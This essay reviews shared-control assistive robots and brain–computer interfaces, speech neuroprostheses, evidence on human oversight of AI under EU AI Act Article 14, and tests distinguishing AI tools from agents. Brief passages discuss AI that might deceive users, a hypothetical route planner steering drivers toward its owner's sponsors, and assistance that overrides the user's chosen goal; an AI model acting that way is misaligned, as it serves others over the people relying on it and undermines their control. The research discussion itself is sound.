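Now suppose she wants a napkin at 10 degrees, which the camera has not recognised. Even if she steers straight at it, the arm still moves at 31. To make the arm move at 10, she would have to steer at −60, because 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × (−60) = 10. But the jug is at −60. Under the software's assumption, this new command is 32 times as likely if she wants the jug as if she wants the glass. The odds therefore go from four to one for the glass to eight to one for the jug. Her command and the software's now both point at −60, so the arm heads for the jug.

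Every part of this device works as its designers intended, but the napkin was not on its list of possible goals. While the arm moves towards the jug, it does not respond to any of her reasons, so it fails the tracking condition even though her hand has never left the joystick.

A change of mind can cause a similar problem. Javdani and colleagues assume that the user's goal stays fixed during a movement. If the woman reaching for her tea hears that the milk has gone off, software built on that assumption would still count her earlier pushes towards the cup as evidence that she wants it. She can outweigh them by steering firmly away, but this takes time and effort that she may struggle to spare.

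Blending can also fail when both commands are sensible. If a vase is directly in front of the hand, the user might steer 30 degrees to the left of it and the software 30 degrees to the right. Either path would be safe, but with a at 0.5 the arm goes straight into the vase. Javdani and colleagues, who credit this objection to Trautman, point out that blending combines two independent decisions without evaluating the resulting action.

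They also object that blending usually gives no help until the software has settled on a single goal. In their feeding experiment, a blending method took 29.4 seconds on average to become confident enough to assist, and it assisted for only 31 per cent of the time. They propose choosing the movement with the best expected result across all the goals the user might have. Suppose a plate holds three equally likely bites of food. Moving the fork to the middle of the plate saves five seconds whichever bite the user wants. Moving it towards the carrot saves eight seconds if she wants the carrot and wastes four if she doesn't, so its expected saving is 8 × 1/3 − 4 × 2/3 = 0. The software should therefore move the fork to the middle. If the probability that she wants the carrot rises to 90 per cent, moving towards it saves 6.8 seconds on average and becomes the better choice.

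### Performance and the feeling of control

Whether such help gives people more control depends partly on what researchers measure. They can measure how many tasks a user completes, how much effort she spends, how satisfied she is, and how strongly she feels that the action was hers, which they call the sense of agency. The older user studies show that the sense of agency can fall while the other measures improve.

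Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012), in *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, trained ten people with spinal cord injuries to pick up household objects with a robotic arm, for one to two hours a week over three weeks. Some steered every movement of the hand, while the others clicked on an object in a camera picture and the arm fetched it. By the end, both groups took about the same time, and the group with the automatic arm put in significantly less effort but was not correspondingly more satisfied.

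*On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, an earlier conference report on this work by Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, gives the scores. On a scale from −3 to +3, the manual group rated the arm's effect on their lives at 2.19 and the automatic group at 2.00. With ten people in all, that difference could easily be chance, and the automatic group scored higher on the questions about self-esteem. The two reports also disagree about speed, since the earlier one has the automatic group finishing faster. Satisfaction in the automatic group fell sharply when people needed more clicks, with a correlation of −0.90. The correlation in the manual group was only −0.30, so people seem to have been more tolerant of extra clicks when they controlled the arm themselves.

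Javdani and colleagues measured the feeling of control directly. Ten people with experience in robotics picked up three objects, using both ordinary blending and the method that helps with several goals at once. The new method was faster and needed less joystick movement, but participants felt less in control with it and, if anything, preferred blending. One said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". Their ratings of how far the robot had done what they wanted differed less between the two methods. So a device can carry out someone's intention fairly well and still leave her feeling that she didn't do it.

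The same team then recruited 23 able-bodied people to spear bites of food with a fork on a robotic arm, and analysed results from 22. Participants tried direct steering, blending, the new method and full autonomy. Their feeling of control and their use of the joystick both fell from each method to the next. Yet this time they preferred the new method to blending, and they succeeded more often with it than with blending or direct steering. The task was harder than picking up a cup because they had to turn the fork to face downwards, and they valued help with that more than the control they lost.

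Full autonomy was the fastest method, but the robot chose the bite itself, and one participant complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". People might feel quite differently about a robot that works alone on a bite they have chosen. The new method also had faults. When the camera slightly misjudged a bite's position, some users managed to correct the fork, but the software kept pulling it back to the wrong place.

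Able-bodied volunteers may also value steering more because it takes them little effort. *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) studied robot-assisted feeding with people who have mobility impairments, and their ratings suggested that those with less severe limitations expected more of the robot. In a passage quoted in *What AIs are not Learning (and Why)* (2024), Bhattacharjee explains that partly automatic systems can get around the errors of full automation by giving the user more control, but they also need more input, which may be difficult to provide with the user's devices.

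If people differ this much, one solution is to let each user set the division of control. Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) tried this in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* with 17 people, four of whom had spinal cord injuries. All of them settled on a form of assistance. The researchers deliberately let the users decide what counted as good, so the assistance they chose was not necessarily the most efficient.

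### A copilot for brain signals

More recent work applies shared control to brain signals. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), Johannes Lee and colleagues recorded brain activity with a cap of scalp electrodes, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). A decoder turned the signals into movements of a cursor or robotic arm, and an AI "copilot" adjusted those movements. Three of the four participants had no impairment, and the fourth was a man paralysed from the waist down. According to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he hit cursor targets 3.9 times as fast with the copilot, and the others 2.1 times as fast.

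With the arm, participants had to pick up a block and put it on a target. The paralysed man succeeded in none of 32 attempts without the copilot and in 10 of 32 with it. The other three together went from 25 successes in 80 attempts to 63. In a longer task, he had to move four blocks in a set order. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that he could not do this without the copilot but took about six and a half minutes with it. The review puts his success rate at 93 per cent, which presumably refers to blocks (26 of 28) and not to whole sequences, since he made only seven attempts. This rate is probably much higher than in the shorter task because he could go back and correct a misplaced block, whereas an attempt in the shorter task ended as soon as he put the block down anywhere.

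The copilot did the delicate work of grasping and releasing blocks, which happened automatically whenever the arm came within 2.54 centimetres of an available block or target. But the man's own signals must have determined most of the choices, because random placement on the four targets would have put only about one in four blocks in the right place. The copilot did sometimes get in his way. In an early version that also took account of the direction of movement, the arm once picked up a wrong block instead of the right one.

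These results are promising but come from very few people. The researchers stopped testing two more people with spinal cord injuries after a day because their attempts to move their legs did not change the EEG signal clearly enough. Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025) quotes Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer at the Miguel Hernández University of Elche, who points out that the study had a single patient, was not randomised and did not try to imitate the tasks of daily life. He also thinks the copilot helps "without taking control away from the user". The figures for speed and success cannot establish that, because people in the earlier studies performed better but felt less in control.

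The 2026 editorial *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities* describes a system by Douglas and colleagues that lets people either steer robots directly with brain signals or only specify a goal. Giving the robots more autonomy reduced users' workload without making them less accurate. *MESSPa* (2026) tested a shoulder pad that stimulates the user's body while they operate a detachable robotic arm. Compared with a keyboard, the pad significantly increased users' sense of agency. But when the arm was detached and users had no other task, they positioned it slightly less accurately with the pad. The errors were only a few millimetres, so this may not matter much in practice. Even so, neither a stronger feeling of control nor better control is proof of the other.

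### When the device finishes the sentence

Brain–computer interfaces can also produce speech, with the machine contributing some of the words. *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech* (Maslen and Rainey, 2020) describes devices for people who cannot speak. The user vividly imagines saying something, electrodes on the brain pick up activity in the areas that control the mouth and throat, and software works out the sounds. Because the signals are imperfect, a language model estimates which syllables and words are likely to come next and fills in what is missing.

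Maslen and Rainey distinguish technical accuracy from semantic accuracy. A device is technically accurate if each stage, from the electrodes to the artificial voice, faithfully passes on what it receives. It is semantically accurate if it says what the user wanted to say. Suppose a woman's signals are clear for "I'm not" and then become faint. It is dinner time, when she has often said she isn't hungry, so the device says "I'm not hungry" when she meant "I'm not ready". Her carer takes the plate away, even though the electrodes may have recorded her signals perfectly.

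In this example she knows what she meant, but people often don't know so exactly. Maslen and Rainey say that speakers have "hazy intentions". They want to agree, or to object politely, and find the words as they go. If the device says "I see your point, but I'd rather wait", such a speaker may have no finished sentence in mind to compare it with, so there may be no definite answer to whether it was what she meant.

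Maslen and Rainey separate control over producing speech from ownership of its content. Control concerns the part the speaker played in causing the words. She owns the content if she endorses it, so that it represents her well enough. She might control every word of an insult and disown it a minute later. She might also be delighted with a sentence that the language model mostly wrote, because it says what she had been struggling to say. Maslen and Rainey treat responsibility for an utterance as a third matter, so a speaker who disowns a remark may still be responsible for it.

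Endorsement seems a reasonable test, but a tired user may let a nearly right sentence pass because correcting it would take another minute. The listener cannot tell whether she chose the sentence or just gave up. That uncertainty is a serious problem if the sentence is her consent to an operation, though it hardly matters in small talk.

There is reason to give the user of a speech device a veto before it speaks. *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* (van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "executory" control, which helps keep speech voluntary, from "guidance" control, which helps the content match what the user means. Having the user start the output with a signal could strengthen executory control, but it might make conversation slower and less continuous. Designs for guidance control are still mostly conceptual.

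The device can also misread a veto, because the veto passes through the same noisy channel as her other signals. Suppose the device proposes 200 sentences, of which 20 are wrong, and it reads her yes or no correctly 95 per cent of the time. The veto stops 19 of the 20 wrong sentences, but it also blocks nine of the 180 right ones. She might find the veto worthwhile when talking to her doctor but maddening at a party. A device could speak casual remarks at once and hold back consent, purchases and written messages until she confirms them.

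A person who speaks through an assistive device should normally be the only one who can veto what it says. If a relative could block her sentences, or a manufacturer's filter removed her swear words, her speech might become more polite, but somebody else would be deciding what she can say. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues list both external control and predictive language models as possible causes of a loss of user control.

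Maslen and Rainey think that for movement, the user mainly needs to select the goal. For speech, she also needs control over the process, even if this makes the device less efficient, because her choice of words is part of what she expresses. This seems broadly right. Few people care which way their elbow bends as they reach for a cup, but many would mind if a device turned their "no" into "I'd prefer not to, thank you". However, some users in the grasping experiment disliked the way the robot moved even when it brought them the right object, which suggests that the contrast isn't complete. The way a person moves also matters in activities such as painting or stroking a child's hair.

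### Control over a movement and control over a life

For many disabled people, controlling every movement is not a realistic option. If eating with a joystick-controlled robotic arm takes so much effort that people don't attempt it, they may have to choose between an arm that does part of the steering and a carer who holds the fork. With a carer, the user controls none of the movement and has to wait until the carer is free. An arm that does most of the steering may let the user decide when to eat, how fast, and with whom.

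A person with quadriplegia quoted in *Robot-Assisted Feeding* (Bhattacharjee, Sadigh and Srinivasa, 2023) says that the technology gives "more independence, making me feel more free". *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) reviews trials of feeding robots in homes, offices and cafeterias and concludes that sustained use outside the laboratory can increase people's independence and control during meals. It also describes a trial in which 11 older adults directed a feeding robot by voice through a large language model. Someone who tells a robot "a smaller piece, please" no longer steers it with a joystick, but may get a meal much closer to the one she wants.

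The exchange is worse when the device also chooses the goal, as it did with the marshmallow, or when stopping it is harder than doing the task by hand. Someone who always clicks on the object also misses practice that can help later. In Kim and colleagues' three-week study, the people who steered manually learned to finish faster and with fewer commands. For a patient recovering from a stroke, the effort may be the treatment, which is why rehabilitation robots can adjust their help to the patient's engagement and performance.

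The user should also have more say over these trade-offs than people usually have over software that affects them. Wolkenstein, Jox and Friedrich (2018) point out in *Brain–Computer Interfaces* that a bank uses an algorithm to make decisions about other people, whereas a person who steers a wheelchair by brain signals both uses the algorithm and is the person it mostly affects. If she would rather bump into her own kitchen table now and then than have the chair correct every turn, that is largely her decision. On a crowded pavement the chair could hit someone else, so she has a much weaker claim to switch the correction off there.

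## Do people in practice control the systems that assist them?

The European Union's AI Act counts on people to control the riskier AI systems they use. Article 14 of the Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help to diagnose disease. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Manufacturers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and must enable the overseer to do five things:

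- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it, with a button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

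None of this applies yet. The duties for many high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems put on the market before the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If a private clinic buys the doctor's diagnostic aid in 2027 and the manufacturer leaves the design alone, Article 14 may never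 apply to it.

Article 14 requires manufacturers to make oversight possible, but a doctor with a manual and an override button may still miss the aid's mistakes. Researchers have been studying this problem since long before the Act.

### Why checking a machine is hard

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which discussed industrial plants where computers had taken over most of the operators' work. Designers automate a plant partly because they consider human operators unreliable, but the operators must still do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. Usually that means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

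People are bad at both monitoring automated systems and taking over from them. Bainbridge noted that even a motivated person cannot keep her attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Taking over is hard because it happens when something unusual has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual. But she has had less practice because the machine does the routine work. She may also be unable to tell whether the machine is right. If designers installed it because it makes better decisions than she does, she can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may require the most spending on operator training.

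Partly automated cars have the same problem. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* summarises research showing that drivers who supervise a car for long periods lose track of the traffic and of what the car is doing. Their minds wander even when they are not using a phone, and they need time to regain awareness in an emergency. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, measured how drivers responded when automatic steering failed. Drivers' response times depended on how severe the failure was and how much else they had to think about. A model based on these results predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures.

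A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A doctor might prescribe antibiotics because a diagnostic aid wrongly reports pneumonia, or miss a real case because the aid reports nothing. The sign of bias is that she agrees with the aid about as readily when it is wrong and she could have noticed. Frequent agreement alone isn't evidence of bias, because she should usually agree with an aid that is nearly always right. People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice because they distrust machines.

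### When a check makes things worse

Even an attentive reviewer may not improve the results. Suppose a diagnostic aid answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has pneumonia, and is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. The doctor reviews every answer. She corrects 40 of the aid's 100 errors but also overturns 60 of its right answers. The final number of correct diagnoses is

900 + 40 − 60 = 880.

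So accuracy falls from 90 to 88 per cent, although she caught two in five of the aid's errors. On a yes-or-no question, a reviewer raises accuracy only if more than half of her overrides are correct. In terms of rates, she needs

c × e > f × (1 − e),

where e is the aid's error rate, c is the share of its errors that she corrects, and f is the share of its right answers that she overturns. Here c is 40 per cent and f is about 7 per cent, which sounds like fairly good judgement. But the aid gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so even a low rate of mistaken overrides produces many of them.

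This gets harder as the aid improves. If a new version is right in 990 of 1,000 cases and the doctor reviews it as she did before, she corrects 4 errors and overturns 66 right answers. Accuracy falls from 99 per cent for the aid alone to about 93 per cent with her review. To match the aid's accuracy, she could overturn only 4 of the 990 right answers.

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but mistakes are rarely equally serious. If the 40 errors she corrected were missed cases of pneumonia, and the 60 right answers she overturned led only to an extra scan, her patients would probably be better off with her review. The purpose of Article 14 is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights rather than to maximise the number of correct answers. Accuracy also doesn't measure how much control she has over the system.

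### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well they did together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution.

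Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The researchers measured these differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of the scores. The gain over people alone was 0.64, which means an average result with AI would beat about 74 per cent of results without it. The loss compared with the better of the two was smaller, at −0.23.

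Much depended on who was better to begin with. When the people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone, with a g of −0.54. One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
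| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate in both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who know a subject well can also tell when to trust the AI. The people judging hotel reviews did little better than guessing, so they had no good basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject. If this explanation is right, human checks work best where the AI is weaker than the person, and they will help less as AI systems improve.

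Results varied widely around the average. The loss was clear in tasks where people chose between fixed options, while tasks in which they created something, such as a text or picture, showed a gain that could be due to chance. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI systems, notes that the analysis found no overall gain or loss in studies from 2022 and 2023. The analysis also left out tasks that a person or a machine cannot do alone, such as those involving the robotic arm, where the user would have no result without the software.

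Later work on generative AI, which produces text or images, supports the main finding. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 mostly newer papers. People did better with AI than alone (g = 0.53), but human-AI combinations again did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. AI agents also did nearly all the searching and data extraction for the review, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The loss looks larger than in 2024, but the two estimates are too uncertain to establish that it has grown.

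### Watching the obstacle and not braking

A person can fail to intervene even when she sees the problem. In a Volvo Cars test-track experiment, published by Trent Victor and colleagues in 2018, participants supervised a car that steered and braked for itself very reliably. After about 30 minutes, the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the automation did not avoid. Of the 76 drivers, 21 crashed into the object while looking at it. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, in The Straits Times, gives this figure as "almost 30 per cent".

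The researchers had told drivers about the car's limits and their duty to supervise it, and reminders during the drive kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. But those who crashed seem to have expected the car to deal with the obstacle. They had a clear view and a working brake, so they were physically able to intervene, but half an hour of good automatic driving had given them no reason to think they would need to.

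The experiment took place on a test track, where some drivers may have assumed that Volvo would not let them come to harm. The obstacle also appeared suddenly, so they had little time to overcome their expectation. Still, the experiment casts doubt on the idea that an overseer will act as long as she is paying attention and knows the rules.

### Taking the machine's answer as one's own

Drivers have little time to think, but the participants in Shaw and Nave's (2026) *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* could take as long as they liked. They worked on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. A well-known puzzle of this type asks the price of a ball if a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say ten cents, but the answer is five. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some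 puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, with 359 participants, people without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to be right, but only 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they consulted it, they followed its wrong answers about 80 per cent of the time. They were also more confident than people without the chatbot, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

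Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from handing over one step while still thinking about the problem, as when someone uses a calculator. People who trusted AI more were more likely to surrender, while those who enjoyed hard thinking or scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

The chatbot raised people's scores by about 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered them by about 14 when it was wrong, so these figures don't show that it made people worse off overall. If people behaved the same way with a more or less accurate chatbot, having access to it would raise their average score as long as it was right more than about 36 per cent of the time. Surrender might therefore work fairly well for most purposes. It is still a problem for control, because people's results depended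 so heavily on the chatbot's, and their confidence was a poor guide to when it was wrong.

The study is a preprint, and its participants may have made less effort because the puzzles had no serious consequences. They also had no reason to expect the chatbot to mislead them. A doctor has more at stake and more relevant knowledge, but also far less time for each case. A traveller who approves an agent's bookings one after another may have even less reason to stop and think.

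### Clinicians with language models

Evidence from trials with clinicians is mixed. In a 2025 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients described in written cases. Those who could use the language model GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only conventional resources, and spent about two minutes longer on each case, so they do not appear to have accepted its answers without thought. But GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the physicians who used it, so the trial provides no clear evidence that their review improved on its answers.

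In a 2025 preprint, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested how wrong advice from AI affects physicians' diagnoses. They gave six written cases, with advice from ChatGPT, to 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. One group received sound advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. Average diagnostic scores were about 85 per cent in the first group and 73 per cent in the second. So the training did not fully protect the physicians from bad advice, although the study had no untrained group to show whether it had helped.

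Both trials used written cases rather than patients, and neither lasted long enough to show how clinicians' habits change over months of use. Newer models have also surpassed the ones tested. Better models will make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be harder for physicians to notice.

### Losing the skill to check

A clinician who relies on an aid may also get worse at working without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of this in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish endoscopy centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

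The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced the software and the three months after. The 19 doctors were all experienced. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4 per cent) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the second period.

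The study does not establish that the software caused the decline, because it was not randomised and the patients may have differed between the two periods. Once the software was available, for example, doctors may have used it for some kinds of patients more than others. Season or chance trends could also explain the decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which reports a later Norwegian trial, still describes the evidence on whether such software improves or erodes doctors' skills as scarce.

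If the decline is real, it matters most when the software fails or is unavailable. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review of AI-assisted colonoscopy, reports that randomised trials have consistently found higher detection rates while the software is in use. Patients may therefore benefit on most days. But the doctor is also supposed to catch the software's mistakes, and she may be losing the skill to do so, which is one of the ironies Bainbridge described.

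### Can oversight excuse a bad system?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks findings like these undermine rules such as Article 14. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight and argues that they fail to help and also do harm.

He starts from the evidence that people usually cannot do what these policies ask of them. They follow bad advice, reject good advice and struggle to tell the two apart. If so, adding a human reviewer makes a faulty algorithm easier to adopt without making it safe. An agency that wants to use unreliable software to decide who receives a benefit can answer objections by promising that an official will make the final decision. The public gets a false sense of security, and the agency and the vendor can blame the official when something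 goes wrong.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan, and a democratic process would approve or reject it.

Defenders of human oversight can reply that many of these failures come from bad working conditions. A doctor's performance isn't a fair test of what people can do if the doctor has 30 seconds for each scan, no information about the aid's weak points and a manager who questions every override. Article 26 of the AI Act addresses part of this by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The bird pictures also show that people who are good at a task can improve considerably on a machine.

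This reply is partly right, because time, information, training and authority are probably necessary for useful oversight, and Article 26 does not explicitly mention time. But the evidence does not show that they are sufficient. The Volvo drivers knew the car's limits and had full authority to brake, and the physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training. Green's proposal also seems reasonable even if oversight often works, because it only requires an organisation to find out whether its own overseers can do the job before it relies on them.

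### What helps, and by how much

Some obvious remedies have done little in experiments. Article 14 calls for overseers to be aware of automation bias, but telling drivers about the car's limits did not prevent the crashes at Volvo. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor information about the AI's confidence significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 analysis, however, people gained more from generative AI when it gave explanations. This could be because explanations help people check an answer, or because they make people more willing to follow it, which raises scores whenever the AI is usually right.

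Shaw and Nave had more success with incentives and feedback. In their third experiment, with 450 participants, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. When these people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent in the control group. They also followed it slightly more often when it was right, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad.

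The group given financial incentives and feedback still solved only 45.5 per cent of puzzles when the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 64.2 per cent without a chatbot. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the incentives from that of the feedback.

Suppose a doctor used the diagnostic aid that is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and rejected its answers at the same rates as this group, which rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers and about 8 per cent of its right ones. She would correct 42 errors and overturn 70 right answers, leaving 872 correct diagnoses. At the control group's rates, the total would be only 808. Incentives and feedback would therefore prevent most of the damage, but her review would still leave 28 fewer correct diagnoses than the aid alone. These figures are only an illustration, because a doctor would probably reject fewer answers from an aid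 that she knew to be right nine times in ten.

Giving the person and the machine different parts of the task looks more promising. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that planned such a division, and their average gain could easily have been due to chance. With many more studies, the 2026 analysis found that when people and AI divided the work, the combination did better relative both to people alone and to the better of the two. The researchers did not assign studies to one arrangement or the other, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. But the idea makes sense, because a person who does her own part doesn't have to spend the day looking for rare mistakes in the machine's. For instance, the aid might measure every shadow on an X-ray while the doctor decides what the shadows mean for the patient.

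The usual advice on skill loss comes from aviation. According to The Straits Times, airlines teach pilots how automatic systems work and fail, and encourage them to fly by hand now and then. This is sensible, but occasional practice may not be enough for every skill. The Polish endoscopists were still doing some colonoscopies without AI when their detection rate fell.

A hospital could also test its own doctors by mixing scans with a known diagnosis into their ordinary work and sometimes showing an incorrect report from the aid. It would need safeguards so that no test case affected a real patient. The hospital would learn how often each doctor catches the aid's errors and how often she overturns its correct answers, and it needs both rates to judge whether her review helps. Telling her the correct diagnosis straight afterwards would also give her immediate feedback, which doctors rarely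 get from ordinary cases.

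## What separates a tool from an agent?

A doctor using a diagnostic aid has a chance to catch mistakes in its report, because nothing happens to the patient until she acts. A traveller whose booking software pays for the wrong hotel may find out only after the payment has gone through. Because of this difference, many people would call the diagnostic aid a tool and the booking software an agent. Philosophers and computer scientists use several different tests, however, and a system can be a tool by one test and an agent by another.

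### Displaying an action or carrying it out

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed the simplest test. His *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (2012) criticised the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of very powerful AI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the relevant passage, which describes both as programs that first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. An agent then carries out that action, whereas a tool displays the result in a form the user can understand, including what the action would probably lead to and which other actions scored well.

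Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores several routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. Suppose the best route takes 30 minutes and the next best takes 34. A driver who knows that the faster route passes a school at home time can choose the slower one. If she takes a self-driving taxi instead, it might make the same calculation, but it then drives her past the school. By his definition the taxi is an agent, although it is no better than Google Maps at planning routes.

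Karnofsky thinks a tool of this kind has no motive to deceive anyone. Neither of its steps is an instruction to bring about a high score in the world, so he considers it a category error to say the program wants something. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an edited exchange between him and the programmer Jaan Tallinn, contains a two-line version, in which one line predicts the result of a hypothetical action and the other prints the prediction.

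The definition is easy to apply when a system finishes calculating before anything happens. The robotic arm's software, however, continuously carries out what it calculates, always mixed with the user's own command. She would probably call the arm a tool, but the definition doesn't clearly classify it.

Booking software raises a different problem because it may have to act before it can calculate. To learn the full price of a flight, it might need to enter the traveller's name on an airline's website and hold a seat. Karnofsky anticipates this sort of objection. He thinks a tool should treat its data as fixed, perhaps with a short list of safe actions for collecting more, and otherwise explain to the user why more data would help. That works for looking up prices, but whether holding a seat belongs on the list depends on the consequences for the traveller, which can't be determined from the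 definition.

It also matters whether the person who carries out an action understands it. In *Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky, Stuart Armstrong points out that the best plan for a complicated goal may consist of obscure steps, such as typing a particular sequence of commands. The user then depends on the tool's summary of what those steps will do. If she types the commands without being able to judge the summary, she is in much the same position as the weapons operator who fires whenever a light goes on, and the system counts as a tool only because it doesn't carry out the steps itself.

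### Whose goals does it serve?

In ordinary speech, a tool serves somebody's purposes, while an agent has purposes of its own. Computer scientists have not agreed on whether an agent needs its own purposes. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions of AI agents. Franklin and Graesser wrote in 1997 that an autonomous agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda". Two years later, Wooldridge required only that agents act autonomously to meet their "design objectives".

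Human agents often serve other people's goals. A travel agent books the holiday her client wants, and a lawyer acts for his client. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note, the law has well-developed principles for these relationships, including on the limits of an agent's authority and the duty of loyalty. Software that books a trip for a traveller resembles these agents because it acts on the traveller's behalf.

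It is also unclear what it would mean for software to have goals of its own. Karnofsky concedes that one could find a goal to fit whatever Google Maps does. A commenter in the forum discussion *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs* suggests that its goal could be to arrange the pixels on the user's screen to show the shortest route, with complete indifference to everything else. The commenter adds that one could probably describe a nuclear explosion as having a goal too. Goals that are merely chosen to fit a thing's behavior don't help distinguish agents from anything else.

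The question still matters to people who rely on a system. Suppose a route planner shows drivers a detour past petrol stations that pay its owner. It only displays the route, so it is still a tool by Karnofsky's definition, but it partly serves its owner instead of the driver.

### When it helps to assume a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took a more practical approach, asking when we can predict a system well by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. He called this the "intentional stance". *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) summarises the resulting view of agency as the idea that we can usefully understand an agent's behaviour as trying to optimise an objective. If a traveller tells her booking agent to spend at most £120 a night, she can predict that it will pass over a hotel at £150, even if she knows nothing about its code. We can treat a thermostat the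 same way, but we gain almost nothing, because "it turns the heating on below 20 degrees" is just as simple and more exact.

On this view, agency comes in degrees and depends partly on what the observer already knows. One difficulty is that a goal may fit a system's behaviour by accident. Kenton and colleagues imagine a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. Its behaviour fits the goal of reducing the flow of water, so a definition based only on what a system actually does may count the rock as an agent. They object to a mathematical version of the intentional stance rather than to Dennett himself, who could reply that attributing goals to the rock would not help anyone predict what it does next.

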